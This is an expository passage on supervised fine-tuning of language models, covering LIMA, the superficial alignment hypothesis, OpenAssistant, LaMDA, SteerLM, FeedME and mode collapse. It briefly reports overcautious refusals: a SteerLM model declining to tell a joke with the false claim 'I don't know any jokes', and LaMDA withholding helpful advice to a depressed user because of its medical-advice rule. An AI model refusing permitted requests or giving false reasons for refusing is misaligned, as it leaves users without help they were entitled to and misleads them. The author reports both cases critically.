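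### What thirty dialogues changed

All 1,000 of LIMA's training examples had one prompt and one response, so its fine-tuning included no follow-up prompts. The researchers held ten live conversations with the model, and in six of them it failed to follow a prompt within the first three exchanges. In one conversation, LIMA wrote that it would use a time machine to watch the moon landing. When asked to turn this into a fictional essay, it mostly repeated its answer, and it opened a later rewrite with the same sentence.

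Zhou and colleagues then collected 30 dialogues. They wrote ten and adapted the other 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange. They fine-tuned the base model again on all 1,030 examples and held ten more conversations based on the same prompts. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 responses to 1 in 46. In comparisons of whole conversations, the new model did significantly better in seven of the ten and about the same in the other three.

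The test is small, and because the conversations were live, the two versions didn't face identical follow-ups. But a fall from 15 failures to one is unlikely to be luck. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model what people mean when they refer back to something. The model had presumably learned this from the many conversations it read in pretraining, and the dialogues made it more likely to use what it had learned.

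### Whether fine-tuning only selects a manner

Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. OpenAI had said something similar about "unlocking" GPT-3's abilities. Zhou and colleagues added the testable prediction that a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

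If fine-tuning only selects a manner of responding, a good prompt might do the same without changing the model. Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by putting a few carefully styled examples before the user's request. Three examples added about 1,000 tokens. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with such a prompt, while Mistral's fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. The fine-tuned version had apparently also lost some knowledge, since it denied that Facebook had changed its name.

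This is good evidence that much of the manner is available in a strong base model. It doesn't hold for every model, or perhaps for every prompt, since Ouyang and colleagues' reviewers preferred the SFT model to GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given the best introductory text the researchers could find. People also still chose and styled the examples in the prompt.

Imitating a stronger chatbot's manner can earn a model high ratings without making it more capable. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses to a wide range of requests. On 255 new prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, problem solving and coding, the models did no better than their base models and sometimes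 worse. One response about a reinforcement learning method had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong.

A larger base model helped far more than more imitation data did, as the hypothesis predicts. But Gudibande and colleagues also trained a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers that resembled one factual benchmark, and its accuracy on that benchmark rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. So fine-tuning can improve accuracy when the examples concentrate on one kind of question, though some of that gain may come from better use of facts the base model already had.

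If readers rate a confident, well-organised wrong answer highly, as the crowd workers did, then LIMA's results against GPT-4 and Bard don't show how much was due to the model's ability and how much to the style of its answers. The same problem applies to LIMA's finding that more examples didn't help, because ChatGPT graded the answers in that test for helpfulness.

Accuracy behaves differently. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models on growing numbers of examples and measured task accuracy, including on reasoning. Accuracy $P$ closely followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

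$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to the results. If $b$ were 10, for instance, every doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by $2^{0.1}$, or about 1.07. This can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy stops at 100%, but it's a long way from saturation after a thousand examples. The models that started out better at a task also stayed better throughout, so pretraining still mattered a great deal.

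Two more recent studies tried to define "superficial" more exactly. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model could gain from changes to its last layer alone, which converts its internal state into scores for tokens. Those changes weren't enough for good performance on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

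Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that a gain needn't be deep just because the last layer can't produce it. They ask how much information someone has to add to the model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task's complexity as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

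which is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or some extra weights. The hypothesis then becomes a claim that many tasks which would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a base model is available. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the measured lengths are upper limits.

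On GSM8K, three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so it must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining. A 151-kilobyte program brought it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to answer Raghavendra and colleagues, arguing that a little information can be enough for a good score, while the last few points may require far more.

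Their other results fit the original hypothesis less well. The best maths score they could get from the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4%, which required a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. The fully trained version reached 82.8%, and lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. They interpret this as evidence that later training makes existing ability easier to reach. But the best score also rose by 24 points, which is a lot to attribute to a choice of format. Part of the rise may come from practice, because the later training included GSM8K's training problems.

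Their definition also leaves out the original claim about formats. It counts any short program, whether the program changes the model's tone or the way it works through a problem. The studies support the idea that a small dataset can set the manner of a capable base model, but not the stronger idea that fine-tuning can change only manner.

### Facts the model doesn't know

OpenAI warned in 2022 about demonstrations containing facts that the model doesn't know, such as the architect of a little-known town hall. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this problem by fine-tuning models to answer factual questions without a source text and varying the share of examples whose answers were new to the model.

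The models learned the new facts much more slowly than those that agreed with what they had learned in pretraining. As they learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. The usual explanation is that when pretraining provides no support for a fact, the model can lower the loss only by making an unsupported name more probable, and that these updates also make it more likely to give such names in response to similar prompts.

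Later work fits this account. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that when a fine-tuned model meets a question it can't answer, it imitates the training responses to other questions it couldn't answer. The paper also reports that after a model learns new facts, the names in those facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews more recent research and concludes that SFT changes how confidently a model responds more than where it stores facts, and that forcing in new knowledge makes hallucination worse.

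An expert's well-researched answer may therefore be riskier than a plain one, since it's more likely to contain facts the model has never read. Long training may add to the risk by giving the model time to learn those facts. InstructGPT's SFT model trained for 16 epochs, and Zhou and colleagues chose LIMA checkpoints from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

One remedy is to select examples based on what the model can already answer. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites research in which fine-tuning a model on facts it would probably get right gave better test accuracy than fine-tuning it on everything, and preserved more of its earlier knowledge. A developer could ask the base model each question several times and leave out those it never answers correctly. If the model does imitate its training responses to unfamiliar questions, the developer could instead keep those questions and write answers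 such as "I don't know".

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant, an open-source project, collected a much larger dataset. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 461,292 quality ratings and 161,443 messages in 35 languages, including 69,614 replies in the role of the assistant. The volunteers worked on branching conversations, in which several people could answer the same message, and 10,968 of these conversations were complete when the project released the data.

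A team of two or a dozen people can discuss every example, but OpenAssistant had to manage quality through rules and incentives. Volunteers labelled one another's messages for spam, rule-breaking and quality, and ranked competing replies. The website removed messages that several people had marked as spam, and moderators reviewed other reports. Contributors earned points for each reply, and more if others ranked it highly. Moderators had a "Trollboard" that listed the users who had received the most complaints. They also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", and banned anyone they caught pasting in ChatGPT's responses.

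The rules sometimes conflicted. Contributors had to keep replies concise, but the reply page had a progress bar to encourage longer ones. They had to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, which InstructGPT's reviewers had rarely had reason to do. But unclear requests were also against the guidelines, so contributors can't have had many chances to demonstrate this. Replies that admitted ignorance ranked above wrong answers and below correct ones. This ranking is sensible between people, but it favours researched answers whether or not the model has learned the facts in them.

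The thousands of contributors were not a representative group. Of 270 survey respondents, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. A small number of very active volunteers also wrote much of the data.

The project fine-tuned several base models, and the results depend heavily on the test:

| Model | Average on standard language tests | Rating from head-to-head comparisons | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval (coding) |
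|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, base | 60.33 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Pythia-12B, fine-tuned | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Falcon-40B, base | 72.29 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Falcon-40B, top-ranked conversations only | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon-40B, OpenAssistant mixed with other data | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT | not tested | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

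Kilcher and colleagues write that their models consistently outperform the base models, although Pythia's score fell very slightly. The Falcon model trained only on top-ranked conversations had a higher head-to-head rating than ChatGPT, but scored 0.09 on coding, compared with ChatGPT's 0.72. Gudibande and colleagues had found the same gap between how good a model's responses look and what the model can do.

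No test compared LIMA with an OpenAssistant model trained from the same base model, so it is unclear whether LIMA's 1,000 examples are better than the much larger collection written by OpenAssistant's volunteers. The two methods are also more alike than the sizes of their datasets suggest. Zhou and colleagues picked popular answers from public forums, and the Falcon model with the highest head-to-head rating trained only on the conversations that volunteers had ranked first.

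## Quality labels as training text in LaMDA and SteerLM

Developers can use people's judgements to pick examples, as OpenAssistant did, but they can also turn the judgements into text and train on that text. Google did this with LaMDA, a family of conversational models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters, and NVIDIA did it with SteerLM, a method for fine-tuning base models. LaMDA learned to predict a rating after a response, while SteerLM models learn to write a response after a rating.

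### What LaMDA's reviewers labelled

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, divided the quality of a response into three yes-or-no questions. A response is sensible if it fits the conversation and doesn't contradict anything said earlier. Sensibleness alone doesn't make a good conversation, since a program that replies "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to anything else gets a sensibleness score of 70%. Reviewers therefore also judged whether a response was specific. "Me too" is not specific, because it could follow almost any statement, but adding "I love Eurovision songs" makes it so. Finally, they judged whether the response was interesting, for instance because it was witty or made people curious. Reviewers who were in doubt had to choose the lower mark.

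Reviewers held 6,400 conversations with a LaMDA model, and five other reviewers judged each of its responses. A response counted as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of the five agreed. If a reviewer didn't find a response sensible, the researchers didn't ask that reviewer whether it was specific or interesting and recorded "no" for both.

For safety, the researchers wrote a list of rules against content such as slurs, dangerous instructions, medical advice and conspiracy theories. People held another 8,000 conversations with the model, and in some they tried to make it break the rules. Three reviewers checked each of the model's 48,348 responses, and about 86% were safe.

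Everyone in the safety work was based in the US. The people who held the conversations included Google employees and crowdworkers. Of those surveyed, 56% were aged 25 to 34 and 91% had a college degree. The reviewers who labelled the responses were more varied, with 34% in that age group and 77% with a degree.

### One format for answering and scoring

LaMDA answers and scores with the same parameters, because both tasks are next-token prediction on slightly different sequences. A fixed marker separates the conversation so far from the response. For scoring, the name of an attribute and a rating follow the response:

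| Task | Context | Response | Attribute | Rating | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | What's up? | not much. | none | none | The response |
| Scoring | What's up? | not much. | SENSIBLE | 1 | The rating |
| Scoring | What's up? | not much. | INTERESTING | 0 | The rating |
| Scoring | What's up? | not much. | UNSAFE | 0 | The rating |

For a context $x$, a response $y$, an attribute $a$ and a rating $r$, the scoring loss is

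$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = -\log \pi(r \mid x, y, a)$$

This is the ordinary SFT loss with everything except the rating masked. A dull or offensive response can therefore be a useful training example, because the loss trains the model only to rate it correctly.

The researchers then used the scorer to choose examples for the answering task. It rated 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, and they kept the 800,000 it scored as safe, sensible, specific and interesting. Fine-tuning on these made LaMDA more likely to give responses with these qualities. The responses it imitated came from public dialogue, and the reviewers' labels affected only which responses were chosen, through the scorer.

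Thoppilan and colleagues report that the human-annotated data is less than 0.001% the size of the pretraining data. Since pretraining used 1.56 trillion words, the annotated data is under 16 million words. This figure doesn't include the 800,000 selected turns, since they have no human labels.

### Choosing a response without changing the model

When a user types something, LaMDA generates several candidate responses and estimates the probability of a good rating for each. This adds little computation, because the model has already processed the context and the response and only needs to read an attribute name. The system drops candidates whose predicted safety is below a threshold and ranks the others by

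$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Suppose the user says "I love Eurovision" and the safety threshold is 0.8. With invented probabilities, the choice might look like this:

| Candidate | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Me too." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| "Me too. I love Eurovision songs." | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 3.89 |
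| "My cat won it in 1974." | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| An insult to people who watch it | 0.20 | not ranked | not ranked | not ranked | dropped |

With equal weights, the cat would have won by 2.10 to 2.03. The triple weight on sensibleness prevents that.

The selection step doesn't change the model's parameters, so a developer can adjust the threshold or the ranking without training, as the researchers did when they moved responses with YouTube links up the ranking for a music recommender. But running the fine-tuned model without this step would lose some of the benefit. The published results don't show how much, because the fine-tuned models' scores reflect both the new weights and the selection. The pretrained model also had a selection step in these tests, but a cruder one that picked from 16 candidates by probability and length.

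Training for groundedness, the share of responses with factual claims that a reliable source supports, required demonstrations as well as labels. Reviewers looked up the model's claims, recorded their search queries and rewrote its responses to match what they found. LaMDA learned to imitate both the queries and the rewriting. If its draft gives Rafael Nadal's age as 31, it can query a search system, receive the answer 35 and correct the draft. Reviewers also labelled 9,000 turns by whether the model had searched and rewritten correctly.

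### How much LaMDA improved

Other reviewers judged how the models responded to held-out conversations, including attempts to provoke unsafe responses. Each cell in the table gives the pretrained model's percentage, then the fine-tuned model's, and the gain in percentage points. Informativeness is the share of all responses that make a factual claim supported by a known source.

| Measure | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion | 137 billion |
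|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 76.6 to 81.8 (+5.2) | 79.1 to 88.0 (+8.9) | 80.2 to 92.3 (+12.1) |
| Specific | 46.5 to 74.8 (+28.3) | 46.5 to 77.4 (+30.9) | 49.8 to 79.0 (+29.2) |
| Interesting | 10.8 to 23.4 (+12.6) | 11.3 to 22.2 (+10.9) | 15.8 to 25.7 (+9.9) |
| Safe | 84.8 to 93.8 (+9.0) | 87.5 to 93.5 (+6.0) | 88.0 to 95.2 (+7.2) |
| Grounded | 45.0 to 53.0 (+8.0) | 47.1 to 64.6 (+17.5) | 57.9 to 73.2 (+15.3) |
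| Informative | 29.2 to 41.8 (+12.6) | 29.5 to 50.2 (+20.7) | 41.3 to 62.3 (+21.0) |

The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model beat the largest pretrained one on every measure except groundedness. Quality and safety training raised the largest model's groundedness from 57.9% to 67.9% before it learned to search. One possible reason is that reviewers were told to mark factually wrong responses as not making sense.

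The reviewers' labels in the training data didn't record whether a response met the person's need. The researchers tested that separately by giving the models the roles of Mount Everest and a music recommender. Reviewers found 65% of LaMDA's responses as Everest both correct and useful, compared with 18% for the pretrained model. For music, the figures were 57% and 31%. When a user asked Everest how tall it was, the pretrained model suggested that the user was probably not worthy of knowing, while LaMDA gave the height. Training on general qualities of conversation therefore seems to have made answers more useful, although the search training may also have contributed.

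A response labeled safe could still fail to give users what they needed. When someone asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the pretrained model answered "Uranium" and LaMDA told them to see a doctor. But when another user wrote that they were depressed and asked what to do, the pretrained model suggested a walk, then calling a friend, then a psychiatrist, while LaMDA wrote that it watches stand-up comedy, which makes you forget about the depression. The safety rules counted medical advice as a violation, which may have made LaMDA less likely to give the more helpful kind of answer.

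### SteerLM puts the ratings first

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) put the ratings before the response instead of after it. They used seven of the properties that OpenAssistant's volunteers had rated, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9. They then wrote each response's ratings as a string, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

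The method has four steps:

1. Train a language model to read a prompt and a response and predict the ratings string.
2. Use this prediction model to rate all the responses in the training data, including those from datasets without human ratings.
3. Fine-tune a base model on sequences in which the ratings come after the prompt and before the response.
4. Ask the fine-tuned model for responses of the highest quality, rate them with the prediction model, and fine-tune again on the responses with their predicted ratings.

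With $v$ for the ratings, the loss in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L}(x, v, y) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_l \mid x, v, y_{<l})$$

which differs from the ordinary SFT loss only in the added $v$. The loss does raise the probability of bad responses, but mainly when the ratings in front of them are low. At use, the developer or the user supplies the values. NVIDIA's documentation compares this to sorting possible responses into labelled categories, where RLHF reinforces the good ones.

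### The HelpSteer ratings, and one question asked twice

OpenAssistant's ratings for humour and creativity reveal little about why an answer is useful. In *HelpSteer* (2023), Wang, Dong and colleagues therefore collected ratings from 0 to 4 for overall helpfulness and four other attributes. Correctness covers errors and missing facts, and coherence covers clarity and consistency. Complexity is the expertise needed to write the response, and verbosity is the amount of detail.

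About 200 reviewers in the US, hired through Scale AI, rated 37,120 responses from one of NVIDIA's own models after passing a test on 35 sample responses. They judged each response on its own, which Dong and colleagues argue is far cheaper than RLHF's comparisons, since nine responses to a prompt make 36 pairs. That exaggerates the saving, because InstructGPT's reviewers ranked the responses to a prompt once and the pairs came from that ranking.

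Helpfulness correlated strongly with correctness (0.85) and coherence (0.63), but only weakly with verbosity (0.26) and complexity (0.24). Reviewers apparently cared much more about whether an answer was right than about how long it was.

A developer could see the effect of the verbosity rating by sending the question "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" twice, once with the values "helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:1,verbosity:0" and once with verbosity changed to 4. The first response might be one sentence about how green chlorophyll breaks down and yellow pigments that were already there become visible. The second might begin with the same sentence and then cover the shorter days, the nutrients the tree recovers, and why some leaves turn red.

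The two responses separate at the end of the first sentence, where the model has to give some probability to stopping. Suppose that half the training responses which begin this way have a verbosity of 0 and stop there 90% of the time, and the other half have a verbosity of 4 and stop 5% of the time. A model that sees the ratings can learn both figures. Without the ratings, it can only learn the average:

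$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.475$$

The model then stops about half the time, whatever the person wanted. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point more generally, that a model without a label has to infer the kind of text from the context, and its prediction is an average across the possible kinds, weighted by how probable it infers each to be.

Wang and colleagues trained the prediction model on ratings from both HelpSteer and OpenAssistant, but fine-tuned the chat model only on OpenAssistant's conversations, so HelpSteer's reviewers influenced the chat model only through the predicted ratings. The chat model, based on Llama 2 70B, scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades. Wang and colleagues said this was the highest score at the time for an open model trained without data from a more powerful one.

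### Whether weak responses are worth keeping

Discarding weak responses is simpler, but it loses anything the model could have learned from them about facts, language or unusual topics. It also sets one standard for all users, while a model trained with ratings can give a short answer to one user and a detailed one to another.

Dong and colleagues tested each part of their method on a 43-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 graded responses to 80 prompts, and the table gives each total as a percentage of ChatGPT's:

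| Change, added in order | Score |
|---|---|
| All OpenAssistant conversations, without ratings | 79.7% |
| Human ratings added | 96.2% |
| Only the 3,400 samples with the highest human quality rating | 98.1% |
| Ratings from the prediction model | 102.7% |
| Two more datasets added | 103.7% |
| Second round on the model's own responses | 104.2% |

The 16.5-point jump shows that ratings help a great deal when the data mixes good and bad responses, but not that keeping the bad ones is better than discarding them. With human ratings, training on the 3,400 best samples worked slightly better than training on the whole collection, and no experiment used those samples in ordinary SFT without ratings. But Dong and colleagues used all the conversations for their final model, so weak responses may become useful once a prediction model has made the ratings more consistent.

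GPT-4's grading may have favored SteerLM because its responses were longer. They averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer responses. Twelve volunteers also preferred SteerLM, but by a smaller margin, and the two systems' uncertainty ranges overlapped.

### What the ratings can't control

Asking a model for one attribute may also change others. In those tests, Dong and colleagues asked for the maximum quality and helpfulness and had no rating for length. If the volunteers gave longer answers higher ratings, the model would have learned to write long answers when asked for good ones. HelpSteer's separate verbosity rating can reduce this problem only if someone uses it. By default, Wang and colleagues requested a 4 for both verbosity and complexity, although the responses in HelpSteer averaged about 1.5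 on each.

Many combinations of values also have few examples or none. Five attributes with five levels each make 3,125 combinations, so HelpSteer has an average of about 12 responses per combination. The responses are unevenly spread because attributes such as correctness and helpfulness rise and fall together. A request for a very helpful answer full of errors is therefore close to meaningless. When Dong and colleagues generated responses for the second round of training, they avoided such requests by using only combinations that occurred in their data.

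Even for a reasonable combination, nothing in the loss checks that the model's own response matches the request. *HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies this as a weakness of the original method and proposes SteerLM 2.0. It starts from Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x, v) \propto P(y \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, y)$$

A prediction model estimates the last factor, which is how likely a response is to get the requested ratings. SteerLM 2.0 generates several samples and trains the model to make those that fit the ratings more likely. LaMDA used a similar estimate to choose among candidates, but it had to repeat the selection for every user.

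*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), which conditions on written feedback instead of numbers, reports another problem with SteerLM. Its version of SteerLM moved far from the SFT model and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. That version differed from the original in several ways, so the original may not have the same problem.

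Control was uneven in Dong and colleagues' demonstrations. On 100 provocative prompts, raising the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 raised the measured toxicity only from 0.063 to 0.104 on a scale from 0 to 1. The humour setting had a stronger effect. At 6 or below, the model answered "Tell me a joke" with "I don't know any jokes", but at 9 it told one. At 9, it also answered a question about a good way to spend a day with "By spending it with you, of course!" Dong and colleagues see the refusal as useful for a formal chatbot, but the model failed to do what the user asked and gave a false reason.

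The numbers also hide disagreement between reviewers. Some people rarely give full marks, and others misread the instructions. Dong and colleagues say the prediction model evens out such differences, and the rise from 98.1% to 102.7% supports this. But the same averaging removes real differences in taste. LaMDA's majority votes also did this, since a joke that three of five reviewers found interesting got the same label as one that all five did. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine patterns of disagreement and that reviewers' social and cultural norms may explain some of the disagreement.

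### Control by attributes since 2025

*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2's ratings to describe people with different preferences, and tests how well a model can adjust to each. *ORBIT* (2026) aims for responses that are helpful, coherent and concise at once by changing the model's internal activity as it runs, without fine-tuning or using the human ratings.

Later work also fine-tunes models with an attribute in the prompt, but for narrower tasks. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) fine-tuned small Llama models to write short biographies, with the subject's gender stated in the request. A developer can then set the proportion of men and women in the output, for example to 50/50. Gender is a fact about the subject, so labeling it doesn't require a reviewer to judge quality.

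Castillo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning comes too late in training to control a model reliably, and that instructions shouldn't share an input with the text they govern. SteerLM puts its ratings in the same input as the conversation, so a user's words could in principle outweigh them. Castillo and colleagues instead trained a 3-billion-parameter model from the start with a separate input that describes the coming text and that the conversation can't alter. The descriptions came from an automatic analysis of another model's internal activity, without human ratings. A 400-million-parameter version was easier to steer and harder to subvert than a conventional model of the same size trained with the same recipe.

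## Training on top-rated responses in text-davinci-002

OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002, a model it offered to customers in 2022, only on responses that it wanted the model to imitate. Some were demonstrations written by reviewers, and the rest were model samples that reviewers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI called this method FeedME. Unlike SteerLM, which keeps weak responses in the training data and labels them as weak, FeedME excluded every sample rated below 7, so a sample rated 6 had no more influence on the model than one rated 1.

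OpenAI's Jan Leike said that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models, if any. The reviewers were therefore choosing mostly among responses from models that had already been fine-tuned. Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained those models.

### Why people took it for a reinforcement-learning model

OpenAI used the name InstructGPT both for Ouyang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning models and for the models it offered to customers. A side note in its announcement mentioned a "similar but slightly different training method" for the customer versions, but gave no details, and most people missed it. In September 2022, Scott Alexander wrote in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* that OpenAI had "rewarded" the newest GPT-3 for good answers and "punished" it for bad ones. That November, Janus (2022) described text-davinci-002's odd behavior at length in *Mysteries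 of mode collapse*. Janus is the pseudonym of a researcher then at the AI alignment company Conjecture. The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF".

Within two weeks, several sources had told Janus that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF for this model. Janus had discussed it with dozens of people over several months, and none had objected. OpenAI then published an index of its models for researchers, which listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 under FeedME and text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, under reinforcement learning. Scale, which supplied OpenAI with human feedback, makes the same distinction in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

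Reinforcement learning had seemed a natural explanation for why a model kept giving the same answer, since it makes high-scoring answers more probable. Once that explanation was ruled out, people had to ask whether training a model to imitate good samples could have a similar effect.

### What filtering does in the ideal case

Suppose that the samples for a prompt $x$ come from the model itself, which gives response $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$. A reviewer gives that response the top rating with probability $a(x,y)$. By Bayes' rule, the responses that pass have the distribution

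$$\pi_1(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)}{Z_0(x)}, \qquad Z_0(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\,a(x,y')$$

where $Z_0(x)$ is the overall pass rate for the prompt. The average SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, $\pi_1$ is therefore the fine-tuned model.

As an invented example, someone asks whether God exists. The model responds with a rant from a comment thread 60% of the time, a civil argument for one side 30% of the time, and a survey of the main views 10% of the time. Reviewers give the top rating to 5% of the rants, 30% of the arguments and 60% of the surveys. Out of 100 samples, 3 rants, 9 arguments and 6 surveys pass, so half of the training examples are arguments. The developer can then sample from the new model and filter again:

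| Response type | Pass rate | Before | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rant | 5% | 60% | 16.7% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Argument for one side | 30% | 30% | 50.0% | 41.9% | 27.2% |
| Survey of views | 60% | 10% | 33.3% | 55.8% | 72.5% |
| Overall pass rate | | 18% | 35.8% | 46.2% | 51.7% |

The share of one-sided arguments rises and then falls, although reviewers pass them at the same 30% rate in every round. A response type gains share when its pass rate is above the overall rate, which is 18% for the original mix and 35.8% for the next. After $n$ rounds, each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)^n$, so every type except the one with the highest pass rate eventually shrinks towards zero, even types that reviewers often like and some users would prefer.

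Filtering also changes which prompts the model trains on. If half the sampled thank-you notes get full marks but only 5% of the sampled contract explanations do, the same number of samples yields ten times as many training examples for thank-you notes. The model then trains least on the kinds of requests that earlier models handled badly. Demonstrations can fill this gap, since a reviewer can write a good answer to a prompt even when every sample failed.

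Because OpenAI sampled from earlier models, $\pi_0$ in the formula should be the mixture of those models' distributions. If those models rarely gave one-sided arguments, few such arguments could pass, however often the base model would have written them.

### Are bugs real, and what is a random number?

Mode collapse is a sharp narrowing of the range of responses a model gives to the same prompt. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution. Researchers had already used the term "mode collapse" for image generators that kept producing the same few pictures.

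Janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" and got nearly the same response every time, beginning with the claim that there is no one answer to this question. The model often gave the next token a probability above 99%. The question "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same text. The base model davinci gave much more varied responses to the question about bugs.

Janus also asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, and started the model's reply with "Ok, the integer is". Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely, but text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than any other number. With other wordings, its most likely number was usually 33, 42 or 97, with a probability from about 10% to 70%. For the prompt Alexander reported, the most likely number was 63, at 36%.

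People are bad at choosing random numbers too, so the model might have been imitating a person. To test this, Janus wrote prompts in which someone reports the roll of a fair die, and the model favoured the highest number. But when Janus had it continue a Python programming session that generated random numbers, its choices were more even than davinci's. The same code worked much less well inside a chat. So the model could still spread its probability over many numbers, at least when the text didn't look like a conversation.

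Newer models seem to have the same tendency. Mihalik, in *Picking a Random Number*, asked models from several developers for a number between 1 and 6, and every major developer had at least one model that always chose 4. The test was informal and appeared on a small blog, but it's easy to repeat.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

When a program generates text from a language model, a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the more probable tokens. At temperature $T$, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a higher one evens them out, and at 0 the program always takes the most probable token. Some people suggested to Janus that text-davinci-002 was just the base model at a lower temperature, in which case raising the temperature should have restored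 the variety.

When Janus tried this, a temperature of 1.4 made little difference and 1.9 soon produced word salad. An invented example shows how this can happen. One token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 0.01%:

| Tokens | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.4 | Temperature 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 99% | 91.6% | 53.1% |
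| Ten sensible alternatives | 0.99% | 6.6% | 14.0% |
| 10,000 nonsensical tokens | 0.01% | 1.8% | 32.9% |

By the time the sensible alternatives have a real chance of being chosen, a third of the tokens are nonsense. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2025) tested aligned models on book reviews and programming tasks and also found that changing the sampling or the prompt didn't restore enough variety. It reports that the narrowing can be useful, since the models wrote efficient code more often.

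The responses about bugs also tended to return to the same ending. Janus changed words partway through a response and let the model continue at temperature 0. After one change, which introduced people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the response still ended with the same sentence, which left it to the reader to decide whether to believe in bugs. Janus calls such endings attractors and found none in the base model, even at low temperatures. Another edit broke the pattern, and the model wrote that bugs are probably real.

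### How much filtering can explain

Filtering can explain why a model hedges on questions about religion or politics. If reviewers gave top ratings to cautious answers on these subjects, such answers would become more common, as the surveys did in the example above. But a sensible reviewer would not give a top rating to an answer that treats the existence of insects as a matter of opinion. One commenter on Janus's post suggested that the model had learned a template for questions like "Are ghosts real?" and applied it to insects as well. This would be an unwanted case of the spillover that SFT depends on. Janus's first idea was similar.

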